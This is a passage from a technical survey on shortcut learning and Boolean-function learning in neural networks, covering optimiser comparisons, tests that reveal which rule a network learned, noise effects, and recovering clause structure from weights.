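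On parity data, Just Train Twice and a similar method called SPARE found the minority group. On a harder staircase task, with degrees 10 and 14 and a fixed set of 60,000 examples, the Jaccard index never reached 0.5. Giving the flagged examples more weight then made the results worse. The four debiasing methods tested lowered the core correlation from 0.56 in the original network to between −0.31 and 0.28. Retraining the last layer on balanced data raised it to 0.62, compared with 0.76 for a network trained from scratch without the shortcut.

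A debiasing method can succeed on a benchmark only because the benchmark's shortcut is much easier to learn than its core feature. Qiu and colleagues argue that this is true of the popular image benchmarks. With the Boolean dataset, a researcher can make the shortcut harder and see whether the method still works.

### A theorem for XOR with a one-variable shortcut

The gradient calculation above starts from a network that has already learned the shortcut. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analyse training from random starting weights. Their data extend the small example to $d$ variables. The label is the XOR of $x_1$ and $x_2$, $x_3$ is the shortcut, and the other $d-3$ variables are irrelevant.

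Their $\lambda$ is the share of examples where the shortcut disagrees with the label, so a smaller $\lambda$ means a stronger shortcut, the opposite of Qiu's convention. Here, $\varepsilon$ is the share that disagrees, so Qiu's $\lambda = 0.9$ is $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons without biases, and SGD trains both layers together on fresh batches. Four neurons are enough to compute the XOR when bits are written as +1 and −1:

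$$\tfrac12\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1-x_2)\big]$$

LaBonte and Muthukumar follow two quantities in each neuron: its weight on $x_3$, and its XOR component, meaning how far its weights on $x_1$ and $x_2$ point in one of these useful directions. With learning rate $\eta$ (the size of each update), training passes through three phases:

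1. **Alignment.** In every neuron, the weight on $x_3$ takes the same sign as the neuron's output weight. This takes roughly $\sqrt{\log d / d}\,/\eta$ steps, a tiny part of the run.
2. **Growth.** The weight on $x_3$ now grows exponentially. The XOR component can grow by a similar percentage at each step, but it gets a much smaller initial push, by a factor of about $\sqrt d$. After roughly $\log\log d/\eta$ steps, the network answers with $x_3$ on nearly all inputs.
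3. **Suppression.** The network is now confident on the majority examples, so they produce little gradient. The weight on $x_3$ keeps growing slowly, while the XOR component stays small. This phase takes up most of the training run.

The theorem describes the network after about $\log d/\eta$ steps, which is long enough for the same kind of network to learn the XOR if there is no shortcut. For moderately small starting weights, the proof covers slightly fewer steps, by a factor of $\log\log d$. As $d$ grows, accuracy tends to 100 percent on the majority group and to zero on the minority group, because the network gives the shortcut's answer on almost every input.

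The proof assumes that $\varepsilon$, the share of disagreeing examples, is much smaller than $1/\log d$. This share must therefore shrink towards zero as the inputs get longer, so even a fixed 1 percent eventually violates the assumption. The proof needs this assumption only for the suppression phase. The weight on $x_3$ grows until the network gives the shortcut's answer a probability of $1-\varepsilon$, and then the disagreeing examples push the weight back down. This is the same balance as in Qiu's calculation, where the shortcut's strength settles at $\log\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}$. Because $\varepsilon$ shrinks towards zero, the network reaches this balance only after the period that the proof covers.

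### Why the core feature can still win at 99 percent agreement

Qiu and colleagues report that their network eventually fitted the core function perfectly even at $\lambda = 0.99$. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because they fixed the share of disagreeing examples at 1 percent and kept training on fresh data, while the theorem applies to a limited number of training steps as that share approaches zero.

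LaBonte and Muthukumar estimate how long the core feature takes to catch up when $\varepsilon$ is fixed. They simplify the network to one representative neuron whose weight on $x_3$ has already reached its balance point. The XOR component then grows exponentially at the rate

$$R = 2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

The factor $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$ is again the gradient that the shortcut leaves. If the XOR component starts at 0.001 and the learning rate is 0.05, it overtakes the shortcut after about 370 steps at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 1,700 steps at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 11,400 steps at $\varepsilon = 0.001$. An experimenter who stopped after 1,000 steps would conclude that the network can learn the XOR only in the first case.

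The calculation ignores interactions between neurons, so these figures only illustrate the trend. There is still no full proof for fixed $\varepsilon$, but simulations with 100 variables and ten neurons support the general picture. When disagreeing examples were common enough, the weight on $x_3$ rose and then fell, and several neurons learned the XOR at around step 500. The neurons again split into two groups, and the network still relied partly on the shortcut.

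The phases also affect how long to train the first network in Just Train Twice. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that it should train at least until the growth phase ends, because before then the examples it gets wrong may not match the minority group.

### Adam and SGD on the same dataset

Both sets of results come from SGD. Adam, a widely used alternative, divides each weight's update by a running measure of the size of that weight's recent gradients, so a weight with consistently small gradients can still move quickly. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared the two optimisers on Qiu's dataset. The core feature was a staircase of degree 8, the shortcut was a single variable with $\lambda = 0.9$, and the other 41 of the 50 inputs were irrelevant. They trained networks of width 20 on a fixed set of 10,000 examples and averaged the results over five random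 seeds.

The table compares the optimisers at the lowest training loss that both reached. "Scale" is the size of the random starting weights relative to a standard choice, and "default" means the standard setting in the PyTorch library.

| Starting weights | Test accuracy, SGD / Adam | Decoded core, SGD / Adam | Decoded spurious, SGD / Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, scale 1 | 89.6% / 97.9% | 0.51 / 0.87 | 0.78 / 0.36 |
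| Normal, scale 0.1 | 96.1% / 97.8% | 0.79 / 0.87 | 0.77 / 0.42 |
| Normal, scale 0.01 | 95.0% / 98.1% | 0.75 / 0.89 | 0.95 / 0.40 |
| Default | 95.6% / 97.3% | 0.75 / 0.84 | 0.54 / 0.42 |
| Default, core degree 9 | 83.5% / 94.2% | 0.23 / 0.70 | 0.74 / 0.51 |

Adam did better in every row, but the size of its lead depends on the starting weights. Its lead in test accuracy is 8 percentage points in the first row, the headline result, and only 2 to 3 points with the other starting weights and the same core feature.

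The test examples appear to follow the same 90 percent mixture as the training data. If so, answering with the shortcut alone would score 90 percent. The SGD networks in the first row did no better than that, and those in the last row did worse, possibly because they had memorised the disagreeing training examples in ways that did not carry over to new ones. For the decoded core correlations, the baseline is always answering "true", which gives 0.27 at degree 8 because the staircase is true on 64 percent of assignments. At degree 9 the function is balanced, so that baseline is zero, and Adam's lead is much larger.

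The training curves qualify Qiu's finding that networks retain the shortcut. The network learned the shortcut early with both optimisers. With SGD it kept the shortcut while slowly learning part of the core feature, but with Adam the decoded spurious correlation soon fell as the core feature became dominant. Retention may therefore depend on the optimiser as well as the strength of the shortcut, although Vasudeva and colleagues also used a different network from Qiu's and made up to 80,000 passes over a fixed dataset.

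Their theoretical explanation concerns a simplified Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient. They prove that, on data drawn from Gaussian clusters, this method learns a boundary that uses both informative inputs, while gradient descent learns one that uses only the simpler input. The same reasoning might apply to the Boolean dataset, because a shortcut that cuts the core gradient to 36 percent of its normal size doesn't change its sign. They have not proved this for Boolean inputs, and noise in small batches could flip the sign of a weak gradient.

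## Testing which function the network learned

A behavioural test feeds inputs to a trained network and compares its answers with those of the target formula, without looking at the weights. The test can detect a wrong rule only if it includes inputs on which the rule and the formula give different answers.

Suppose an experimenter trains networks on data from a flawed generator for $f$. Each positive example has one full clause and two other active variables. The generator builds each negative the same way, then switches off one variable of the full clause without switching on another. Positives therefore have six active variables and negatives have five. At least two rules besides $f$ fit all of this data. The weight rule answers "true" when at least six variables are active, and the pair rule answers "true" when at least six pairs of active variables share a clause. A network might also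 have learned only part of the target and compute $C_1 \vee C_2 \vee C_3$ (the "three-clause rule" in the table below).

### Six tests on the running example

The table lists the tests roughly from weakest to strongest, and per-clause rates take up three rows. A network that computes $f$ would have a false positive rate of 0 and score 100 percent in every other row.

| Test | Weight rule | Pair rule | Three-clause rule |
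|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the same generator | 100% | 100% | 87.5% |
| Balanced labels, six active variables | 50% | 99.4% | 87.5% |
| Balanced labels, ten active variables | 50% | 50% | 88.1% |
| Single-bit flips of training examples | 62.5% | 98.3% | 89.8% |
| True positive rate, only $C_1$ true | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| True positive rate, only $C_4$ true | 99.6% | 100% | 0% |
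| False positive rate, near misses of $C_1$ | 97.7% | 67.0% | 0% |
| Full truth table | 33.1% | 72.3% | 94.9% |

Held-out examples can show that a network memorised its training set, but no number of them can show whether it learned $f$ rather than the weight rule or the pair rule.

Balanced samples remove a cue present in the training data. Here every example has six active variables, and half of the examples are positive. The weight rule therefore outputs "true" for every example. The pair rule is wrong only on negatives with the counts (3,3,0,0), which are 96 of the 7,744 negatives at this weight. When the experimenter has planted a known shortcut, the equivalent test uses the balanced data used to define core and spurious correlation.

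Changing the weight range also exposes the pair rule. With ten active variables, every negative has eight or nine same-clause pairs, so the rule wrongly accepts all of them. The direction of the change matters because with five active variables, the pair rule is right on every input, so it is worth testing several ranges. Changing the sampling method also exposed BERT, a language model that researchers had trained on logic problems.

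For the flip test, the experimenter flips each of a training example's 16 variables in turn and compares the network's output with $f$ after each flip. Switching on any inactive variable of a negative example raises the example's weight to six, so the weight rule outputs "true" for all 11 of these flips, although only one completes the clause. The pair rule fails only on negatives with the counts (3,2,0,0), and only on two flips of each.

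The experimenter has to compare these answers one by one, because a network that learned the wrong function can still have nearly the right average flip rate. On random assignments, flipping a given variable changes the value of $f$ 10.3 percent of the time and the weight rule's answer 9.2 percent of the time.

Per-clause rates show which clauses a network gets wrong. The true positive rate of a clause is the share of "true" answers on inputs where only that clause is true. Its false positive rate, as used here, is the share of "true" answers on near misses of that clause where no other clause is true. An overall accuracy of 87.5 percent could come from errors spread over all four clauses, but the true positive rates show that the three-clause rule misses $C_4$ every time. Kodama and colleagues tuned their unlearning methods with such rates, requiring a rate of zero on the erased clause and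 the highest possible rate on the others. They counted a clause as recovered once its rate reached 80 percent.

Near misses are more informative if the experimenter also groups them by the missing literal. A network that ignores $x_4$ but is otherwise correct has a false positive rate of 25 percent across all near misses of $C_1$. Its rate is 100 percent on those missing the $x_4$ literal and zero on the rest.

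To rule out every other function, the experimenter must test the network on the full truth table and find no errors. A network with a high score can still have a serious gap in what it learned, as the 94.9 percent for the three-clause rule shows. If the table is too large, the experimenter can test random assignments. When $N$ of them produce no errors, the error rate is below about $3/N$ with 95 percent confidence. For the 131,072 assignments that Ghoukasian and Kratsios sample, this bound is 0.0023 percent. With 32 variables, the network could still be wrong on up to about 98,000 rows.

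### Freezing a variable during training

An experimenter can also withhold part of the input space during training and test what the network predicts there. In the simplest version, one variable keeps a fixed value throughout training and varies freely at test time. *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks*, by Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, calls this the canonical holdout. Half of the truth table has no labels during training, so any function on that half is consistent with the training data.

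They hypothesize that gradient descent tends to learn low-degree functions, which are built from parities of as few variables as possible. Dropping the frozen variable makes some of those parities smaller without changing the function's values on the training data, so the network should learn a function that doesn't depend on it.

Take their example with four variables, each written as +1 or −1. If $x_1 = 1$, the label is the product $x_2x_3$, and otherwise it is $x_3x_4$:

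$$g(x) = \frac{1+x_1}{2}\,x_2x_3 + \frac{1-x_1}{2}\,x_3x_4$$

With $x_2$ frozen at 1, the low-degree solution replaces $x_2x_3$ with $x_3$. The influence of a variable is the probability that flipping it changes the label of a random input. For $x_2$ this is 1/2, because $x_2$ matters only when $x_1 = 1$. The paper measures error as half the average squared difference, so the predicted error equals this influence. The share of wrong labels is half as large, or 25 percent, because $x_2$ still has its training value in half of the test inputs.

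Abbe and colleagues prove the result for linear models. In their experiments, ordinary multilayer networks and transformers followed the prediction closely, but their preference for low-degree functions remains a hypothesis.

In our $f$, each variable has an influence of 10.3 percent, so we predict that freezing $x_1$ will cause wrong labels on 5.1 percent of the truth table, or 3,375 rows. The kind of error depends on the frozen value. If $x_1$ is always active in training, the network learns that $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ are enough to satisfy the first clause, and it later accepts near misses that lack $x_1$. If $x_1$ is always inactive, the first clause is never true in training, and the network later fails to recognize it. Overall accuracy is the same in both cases, but the per-clause rates distinguish them.

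A network with a different preference would give different outputs on the unseen half of the inputs. Among the functions that fit the example above, the one with the smallest squared norm outputs 0 there, midway between the two labels. This halves the squared error, but a yes/no answer on that half would still require guessing, and a quarter of all labels would still be wrong on average.

### A missing entry that later predictions reveal

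Freezing a variable removes all information about the withheld rows. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) withholds the label of one truth-table entry but leaves indirect evidence of it. The task is to predict a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all update by the same local rule. In Rule 150, a cell's next value is the XOR of its own value and those of its two neighbours, so the rule has eight entries. Gray chooses one three-cell pattern and excludes every position where it occurs from the training loss, at every time step.

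Parity makes this a sharp test, because changing one bit always changes the label. If the missing pattern is 101, whose correct output is 0, the three patterns that differ from it in one bit (001, 111 and 100) all have output 1. The three at distance two have output 0, and the one at distance three has output 1. Suppose a predictor lets the seven known patterns vote, with weights $w_1 \geq w_2 \geq w_3 \geq 0$ that never increase with distance. The evidence for the correct answer is then

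$$-3w_1 + 3w_2 - w_3 \leq 0$$

In nearest-neighbour voting, the correct value can at best tie. Gray proves that this method, Gaussian-kernel methods, decision trees and random forests all get the missing entry wrong, given standard conventions for ties and empty leaves.

#### How the later steps supply the signal

The network has to predict four consecutive time steps. Suppose part of the row is 0010110. The middle cell has the neighbourhood 101, so its next value is the unlabelled one, $m$. The next row, without the two end cells, is

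$$1,\ 1,\ m,\ 0,\ 0$$

One step later, the three cells around $m$ have the values $1 \oplus 1 \oplus m$, $1 \oplus m \oplus 0$ and $m \oplus 0 \oplus 0$, where $\oplus$ is XOR. Their correct values are 0, 1 and 0, and the loss includes all three because their true neighbourhoods are 110, 100 and 000. If the network applies the known entries correctly, predicting $m = 1$ makes all three values wrong, so only $m = 0$ fits the labels.

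Gray used an equation solver to check that this evidence is sufficient. The solver never identified the missing values from one time step but always did from two, which gave an average of about 31 equations for 12.5 unknowns.

Training must also be able to use the information in the data. Soft unrolling feeds the network's predicted probabilities into the next step, so an error at step two produces a gradient that reaches the prediction at step one. Hard unrolling first rounds the predictions to 0 or 1 and backpropagates through the rounding with an approximate gradient. Without unrolling, the network predicts a single step and receives no evidence about the missing entry.

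#### Success rates

| Rule | Entries withheld | Training | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 150 | 1 of 8 | Soft, 50 epochs | 8 of 80 |
| Rule 150, six patterns only | 1 of 8 | Soft, 220 epochs | 47 of 60 |
| Rule D | 8 of 32 | Soft | 10 of 10 |
| Rule D | 8 of 32 | Hard | 1 of 10 |
| Rule D | 8 of 32 | No unrolling | 0 of 10 |
| Rule 30 | 1 of 8 | Hard | 16 of 80 |

The 220-epoch runs cover only the six patterns that no network learned in the 50-epoch runs. Networks learned four of these patterns in all ten runs, one in four runs, and one in three. Some of the networks that failed had learned a different rule that was consistent with the training data.

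The comparison of training methods comes from Rule D, which combines XOR with AND and OR over five cells. The proof about similarity does not cover this rule, so the evidence that soft unrolling matters and the evidence that similarity cannot explain success come mostly from different experiments. On Rule D, soft unrolling averaged 96.7 percent accuracy on the withheld entries, compared with 65.5 percent for hard unrolling and 63.1 percent for no unrolling. Always giving the most common output for those entries would score 62.5 percent. On Rule 30, however, hard unrolling succeeded in 10 of 60 runs for patterns where a vote of the three nearest neighbours gives the wrong answer.

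Withholding more entries eventually removes too much evidence. On Rule D, all ten runs succeeded with 14 of the 32 entries withheld, but none did with 16. The timing during training also fits the explanation. On Rule 150, accuracy on the missing entry stayed near zero until accuracy on the other entries passed about 85 percent, probably because earlier predictions were too noisy for a wrong value to stand out.

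In a second experiment by Gray, ordinary test accuracy was a poor predictor of accuracy on withheld cases. Transformers had to identify two successive operations on six-bit integers, such as XOR followed by OR, and write out the calculation. Gray withheld one of the 49 possible pairs of operations at a time. Accuracy on the pairs seen in training was between 88 and 94 percent whichever pair was missing, while average accuracy on the missing pair ranged from 9 to 73 percent. For seven of the pairs, Gray also reports a baseline that reconstructs each operation's table from the training data and then tries every pair. It scored at least 99 percent on all seven, so the transformers did not use much of the available information.

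These results show that a small transformer can infer a rule entry it has no direct labels for, even where relying on similarity would give the wrong answer. They leave open whether transformers do this reliably and whether language models do it in ordinary training.

### When the best score belongs to the wrong function

Noise creates a different problem for held-out tests. Peters and colleagues compute each label from a clean input, then flip each input bit independently with probability $p$. The network trains and validates on the noisy inputs with the original labels. The experimenter then uses clean inputs to check whether it has learned the target.

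Networks have learned the target function in some cases. On majorities of three or five variables, the median transformer came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy data and beat the best of 300 LSTMs at modest noise levels. Transformers also learned a parity of four variables among 20 from noisy data more often than LSTMs did, although many runs failed.

Random juntas gave a very different result. The team drew 3,200 functions that depend on five to seven of ten input bits and trained a transformer on 5,000 noisy examples of each. The transformers typically failed to learn the target, even though their accuracy on noisy validation data was near optimal and they overfitted very little.

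#### Why noise changes the best answer

The best predictor for noisy data answers "true" when the original label was more likely true than false, given the noisy input. For a single AND of four variables with $p = 0.2$, if all four variables are active in the noisy input, the chance that all four were active originally is $0.8^4 \approx 41$ percent. The best predictor therefore answers "false" even for this input, as it does for every other. It is wrong on 6.3 percent of noisy examples, compared with 7.4 percent for the AND itself. A network that minimises its validation error will learn to do the same and miss every positive example in a clean test.

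The same noise also changes the best answer for the full formula $f$. If the noisy input has one full clause and no other active variables, the original label was true with probability 41 percent, so the best answer is "false". If two other clauses also have three active variables each, the probability rises to 52 percent and the best answer becomes "true". With noise, partly filled clauses are evidence about the original label, even though they don't affect the target's output.

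Averaging over the noise multiplies the Fourier coefficient of a set $S$ by $(1-2p)^{|S|}$. At $p = 0.2$, this leaves 60 percent of the coefficient for a single variable and 13 percent for a set of four. The best predictor takes the sign of the averaged function, so it usually depends less on large combinations of variables and has lower sensitivity than the target. Peters and colleagues prove that, for random functions of many variables, the best predictor has lower average sensitivity than the target, although individual functions can be exceptions. At this noise level, their formula gives a drop from $0.5n$ to about $0.34n$.

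A parity has only one non-zero coefficient. Noise shrinks it but cannot change its sign, so the parity remains the best predictor. For four variables at $p = 0.2$, even a network that has learned the parity perfectly scores only 56 percent on noisy data. Majority of an odd number of variables is also its own best predictor. With an even number, ties count as true, and this imbalance can make a different function the better predictor. Transformers typically failed to learn a majority of four variables among 30 from noisy inputs. Success on parity and odd majority, the usual test functions, therefore does not reliably predict success on other targets.

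#### A target with an almost equally good rival

On random juntas, transformers may learn a simpler function because it scores better on noisy data or because they prefer simpler functions anyway, and these explanations are hard to separate. To isolate the preference, the team built a target that is true when exactly three or four of eight relevant variables are active. At $p = 0.2$, the best noisy predictor also outputs "true" when two are active, which improves accuracy on noisy data by only 0.4 percentage points but gives the wrong answer on 11 percent of clean inputs. The transformers moved towards the simpler rule, while LSTMs failed by memorising their training data.

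Adding a loss term that rewards sensitive functions let transformers learn the target, but only at the right strength. It did not work for the majority function of four variables, where the rival rule scores much better on noisy data.

The noise in these experiments is heavy. At flip rates below about 10 percent, the best noisy predictor was usually the target itself for juntas of this size. The results could also differ if flips are correlated across variables. But when the best noisy predictor differs from the target, the experimenter needs clean inputs to detect the error, because additional noisy validation data will not help.

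### Methods that guarantee truth-table accuracy

Instead of testing a network afterwards, one can try to prove in advance that a training method will find the target. The method of Ghoukasian and Kratsios, called MACCHIATO, does not use gradient descent. It repeats three steps:

1. Find training examples that differ in one variable, and use them to estimate each variable's influence.
2. Keep the most influential variables, up to a fixed limit, and build a small truth table by majority vote among the examples that share each setting. A logic-minimisation program called Espresso turns the table into a DNF.
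3. Combine this DNF with the current rule by XOR, and treat the remaining errors as the next target.

Let $B$ be the number of input variables, $S$ the largest number of variables that matter at any stage, $m$ the maximum number of stages and $T$ the number of random training examples. If the method has chosen the right variables, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the share of wrong rows in the truth table is at most $\varepsilon$, provided that

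$$T \geq \frac{C\,m}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\ln\frac{m}{\delta} + S\,\ln\frac{eB}{S} + 2^S\right)$$

where $C$ is a constant that the theorem does not specify. The target at the first stage is the original formula, so $S$ cannot be smaller than the formula's number of relevant variables.

The figures here assume $C = 1$, $m = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$. With 3 relevant variables among 1,000, about 12,600 examples guarantee an error below 5 percent, while the full truth table has $2^{1000}$ rows. With 8 relevant variables among 15, guaranteeing an error below 1 percent requires 2.7 million examples, although the full table has only 32,768 rows. For $f$, the term $2^S$ alone equals the size of the truth table. The guarantee is therefore useful when only a few of many variables matter.

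It also assumes that the influences of the chosen variables exceed those of the other variables by more than the estimation error, and that each stage uses a fresh batch of examples. The theorem on estimating influences assumes that the experimenter can observe pairs of inputs that differ in one chosen bit. The number of pairs required grows in proportion to $B \cdot 2^S$ when $2^S$ is the dominant term.

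The practical version reuses its data and relies on such pairs occurring by chance. A set of 4,000 random examples with 23 variables contains on average only one pair per variable, which helps explain the 61 percent accuracy in the hard setting from the first section. The easier setting, with 15 variables and 1,000 examples, has about 15 pairs per variable. There the method reaches 99 percent accuracy, compared with 72.7 percent for a ReLU network of the same size trained with Adam.

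The ranking reverses when the method's limit on variables per stage is too low for the target. The target here had eight relevant variables, the limit was six, and the training data contained all $2^{20}$ rows of a 20-variable table. The method reproduced only 91.8 percent of the labels, while the Adam-trained network reproduced all of them.

Li, Kratsios and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal*, present a model that learns probabilities for the gates and connections of a circuit. Any circuit drawn from the model is guaranteed to be a valid Boolean circuit, whatever the model's parameters. They also prove that suitable parameters exist for every Boolean function, but not that training will find them.

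Li and colleagues score models by exact match, the share of target formulas for which a model gets every row of the truth table right. One wrong row out of 65,536 would lower truth-table accuracy by only 0.0015 percentage points, but exact match would count that formula as a failure. The circuit model scored 97.1 percent, while ordinary ReLU networks scored between 98.7 and 99.9 percent, depending on their size. Since every model was trained on the complete table, these scores measure how well the models can fit a Boolean function and provide no evidence about unseen rows.

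## Finding the formula inside the network

An experimenter has to examine the weights to learn how a network represents $f$, because even a perfect score on the full truth table shows only that the outputs are correct. The hand-built network in the first section has a separate neuron for each clause. Trained networks often spread one clause over several neurons and use each neuron for several clauses, which makes a single neuron hard to interpret.

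### How clauses share neurons

Adler and colleagues explain this arrangement with a theory they call feature channel coding. The variables of one clause share a pattern of positive weights across several neurons, and this pattern is the clause's code. These neurons push the output towards "true". Other neurons have negative output weights and counteract false positives. Two clauses can share a neuron if their codes differ elsewhere.

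A small hand-made example shows how this can work. The formula is $(x_1 \wedge x_2) \vee (x_3 \wedge x_4) \vee (x_5 \wedge x_6)$, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the numbers of active variables in its three clauses. The network has three positive neurons and one negative neuron:

$$p_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1.5), \quad p_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+c-1.5), \quad p_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(b+c-1.5)$$

$$q = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b+c-2)$$

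The output is $4(p_1+p_2+p_3) - 3q$, and the network answers "true" when this value exceeds 3.5. The first clause is encoded in $p_1$ and $p_2$, the second in $p_1$ and $p_3$, and the third in $p_2$ and $p_3$.

| Active variables per clause | Label | From positive neurons | From negative neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,0) | false | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (1,1,1) | false | 6 | −3 | 3 |
| (2,0,0) | true | 4 | 0 | 4 |
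| (2,1,0) | true | 8 | −3 | 5 |

Inputs with fewer than two active variables give 0, and all other inputs are positive and give at least 8, so the network is right on all 64 rows. One active variable from each of two clauses activates only the neuron they share, whereas a full clause activates both neurons of its code. One active variable from each of the three clauses activates all three positive neurons, which total 6, more than the 4 from a single full clause. No threshold could separate these two cases without the negative neuron.

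Seeing which variables belong together requires comparing several neurons, because $x_1$ to $x_4$ all have the same weight in $p_1$.

### Recovering the pairs from the weights

Adler and colleagues trained a network with 16 hidden neurons on the formula of eight random pairs described in the second section. Its first-layer weights form a 16-by-16 table with one row per neuron and one column per variable. They recover the pairs from this table as follows:

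1. Replace each weight with its absolute value.
2. Calculate the correlation between every two columns (120 combinations).
3. Match the variables whose columns are most strongly correlated.

In the small network above, the columns of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both (1,1,0,1), so their correlation is 1. The column of $x_3$ is (1,0,1,1), and its correlation with $x_1$ is −1/3. Taking absolute values of the weights helps because a network can give partners weights with opposite signs. For example, a negative neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ suppresses the output only when $x_1$ is active and its partner $x_2$ is not. These two weights have the same size, but their opposite signs would lower a correlation computed on the signed weights.

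There are 2,027,025 ways to divide 16 variables into pairs, so a completely correct answer is very unlikely to be luck. The method also does not require running any inputs through the network. *Toy Models of Combinatorial Interpretability*, a later version of the same work, stresses that the analysis uses only the weight matrices, without recording the neurons' activity or training a second network to interpret the first.

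Recovery works when the network has learned the formula well. The codes emerge during training as the test error falls, and Kong and colleagues describe the link as tight. That correlation alone doesn't show that the codes cause the accuracy, because much else in the network changes during training.

The experimenter also has to know what kind of structure to look for. In the CNF experiment by Adler and colleagues, the neurons detected violated clauses, so a search for OR-detectors feeding an AND would have found nothing.

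### Turning weights into a written rule

We can know which variables belong together without knowing what a neuron computes from them. *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* (Baugh, Perreault et al., 2025) studies networks whose neurons behave like soft ANDs and ORs, so the networks can be translated into formulas. The usual translation deletes the small weights and makes the remaining ones equal in size, so each AND-neuron becomes one clause.

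This can change the rule. In their example, an AND-neuron with five inputs, coded as +1 for true and −1 for false, outputs "true" when

$$-6x_1 - 2x_2 - 2x_3 + 2x_4 - 6x_5 - 12 > 0$$

The left side reaches its maximum of 6 when every input has the value that makes its term larger. Switching $x_1$ or $x_5$ to its other value lowers the left side by 12, and switching any other input lowers it by 4. The neuron therefore stays true if only one input is switched and that input is $x_2$, $x_3$ or $x_4$, so it is true on four of the 32 assignments. The translated clause is true on only one assignment if the translation keeps all five weights, and on eight if it keeps only the two large ones.

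Baugh and colleagues call such a neuron entangled and split it into several clauses. Here three are enough:

$$(\neg x_1 \wedge \neg x_5 \wedge \neg x_2 \wedge \neg x_3) \vee (\neg x_1 \wedge \neg x_5 \wedge \neg x_2 \wedge x_4) \vee (\neg x_1 \wedge \neg x_5 \wedge \neg x_3 \wedge x_4)$$

Together, the clauses match the neuron on every assignment. A clause may omit a set of inputs if the absolute values of their weights add up to less than half the largest weight. In the example this limit is 3, so each clause can omit one input of weight 2, but not two such inputs.

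Baugh and colleagues tested the method on ten classification tasks, including one of the MONK's problems and four models of gene regulation with known logical rules. The extracted formulas came much closer to the original networks' performance than formulas from the usual translation did. The guarantee of an exact match covers only the AND-neurons and requires binary inputs. The method still simplifies the OR-layer by deleting small weights, so the complete formula can differ from the network.

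### Adding clauses until the codes interfere

Clauses can share neurons only up to a limit. In the 32-input networks of Adler and colleagues, training errors began to appear when there were as many clauses as neurons.

To find the codes in these networks, they looked for neurons in which all four variables of a clause have positive weights. This pattern can also arise by chance. If 16 of a neuron's 32 weights are positive, a randomly chosen clause has four positive weights there with probability

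$$\binom{16}{4} \Big/ \binom{32}{4} = 5.1\%$$

Such a neuron would contain 0.1 accidental codes on average if the formula had two clauses, and about three if it had 64. The signs in any one neuron are therefore weaker evidence when the formula has more clauses.

As Kong and colleagues summarise the theory, a fixed number of neurons can reliably represent only a limited number of clauses, because adding more forces their codes to overlap. This overlap becomes a problem before the available codes run out. Sixteen neurons allow 120 two-neuron codes, any two of which share at most one neuron. But if a formula used all 120, every neuron would serve 15 clauses, and scattered active variables from different clauses would often activate it. Three-neuron codes would give each clause a stronger signal, but at most 40 of them could meet the same limit on overlap.

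Adler and colleagues also note that the sampling distribution changes the patterns they find. One possible reason can be seen in the small network above, whose negative neuron outputs zero unless at least three variables are active. If no training example had more than two active variables, the other three neurons could classify every example correctly, and adding the negative neuron would not reduce the training error. Two networks' codes may therefore differ because their training data were generated differently, even if both networks learned the same formula.

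### Spreading the same weights over more neurons

Kong and colleagues tested the effect of interference by intervening in a trained network. They used eight clauses of four literals each, on 32 variables, and a network with only eight hidden neurons. To see the codes, they computed the Gram matrix

$$G = W_1^\top W_1$$

where $W_1$ is the table of first-layer weights. Each entry of $G$ is the dot product of two variables' weight columns, so a clear code produces a four-by-four block of large values on the diagonal. Four of the eight clauses had clear codes, and the others were more diffuse.

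They then split every neuron into two copies. Each copy kept the original bias and output weight but received only half the 32 variables. Because the split duplicated the output weights, they deleted the smallest weights to keep the number of non-zero weights the same. A clause-aware split sent all four variables of a clause to the same copy, while a random split ignored the clauses. Training then continued for all the networks, including the unsplit one.

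| Network | Hidden neurons | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unsplit | 8 | 78.7% |
| Random split | 16 | 88.7% |
| Clause-aware split | 16 | 99.4% |

Neither extra weights nor extra training can explain the gains. Kong and colleagues attribute them to fewer collisions, meaning neurons that receive all the variables of two clauses. Such a neuron gets conflicting updates because it has to represent both clauses. They estimate that, for large inputs, a random split into $\alpha$ copies multiplies the expected number of collisions by about $\alpha^{-(2k-1)}$ for clauses of $k$ literals, or 1/128 in this case.

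The exact collision counts for this experiment, ignoring the few deleted weights, complicate the explanation. The unsplit network has 224 collisions because each of its eight neurons receives all 28 pairs of clauses. A random split leaves an average of 0.5 collisions. A clause-aware split with four clauses per copy leaves 96, yet it is much more accurate than the random split.

The random split has a different handicap because it breaks up the clauses. When one neuron splits, all four variables of a clause have a 10 percent chance of staying together. With eight neurons, there is a 43 percent chance that no copy receives the whole of a given clause. Kong and colleagues prove that random splitting preserves every clause with high probability if there are enough neurons. But their approximate formula requires about 41 original neurons for a 95 percent guarantee, and the experiment had eight.

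The clause-aware result is therefore the better evidence about interference, because that split keeps every clause intact and reduces only the sharing between clauses. It raises accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, though some of the gain may come from training each copy's bias separately. The random split probably gains accuracy from reduced interference but loses some by breaking clauses. It can still score well because pairs of variables predict the label almost perfectly in data from this generator, as the fourth section showed for $f$.

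As a control, Kong and colleagues gave the copies randomly chosen inputs that could overlap, keeping the numbers of neurons and non-zero weights the same as in the split networks. The control networks generally did worse than the split ones, so adding neurons is not enough by itself. But the control does not isolate the effect of collisions, because choosing inputs at random could also leave some variables out of both copies.

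#### Measuring interference in the weights

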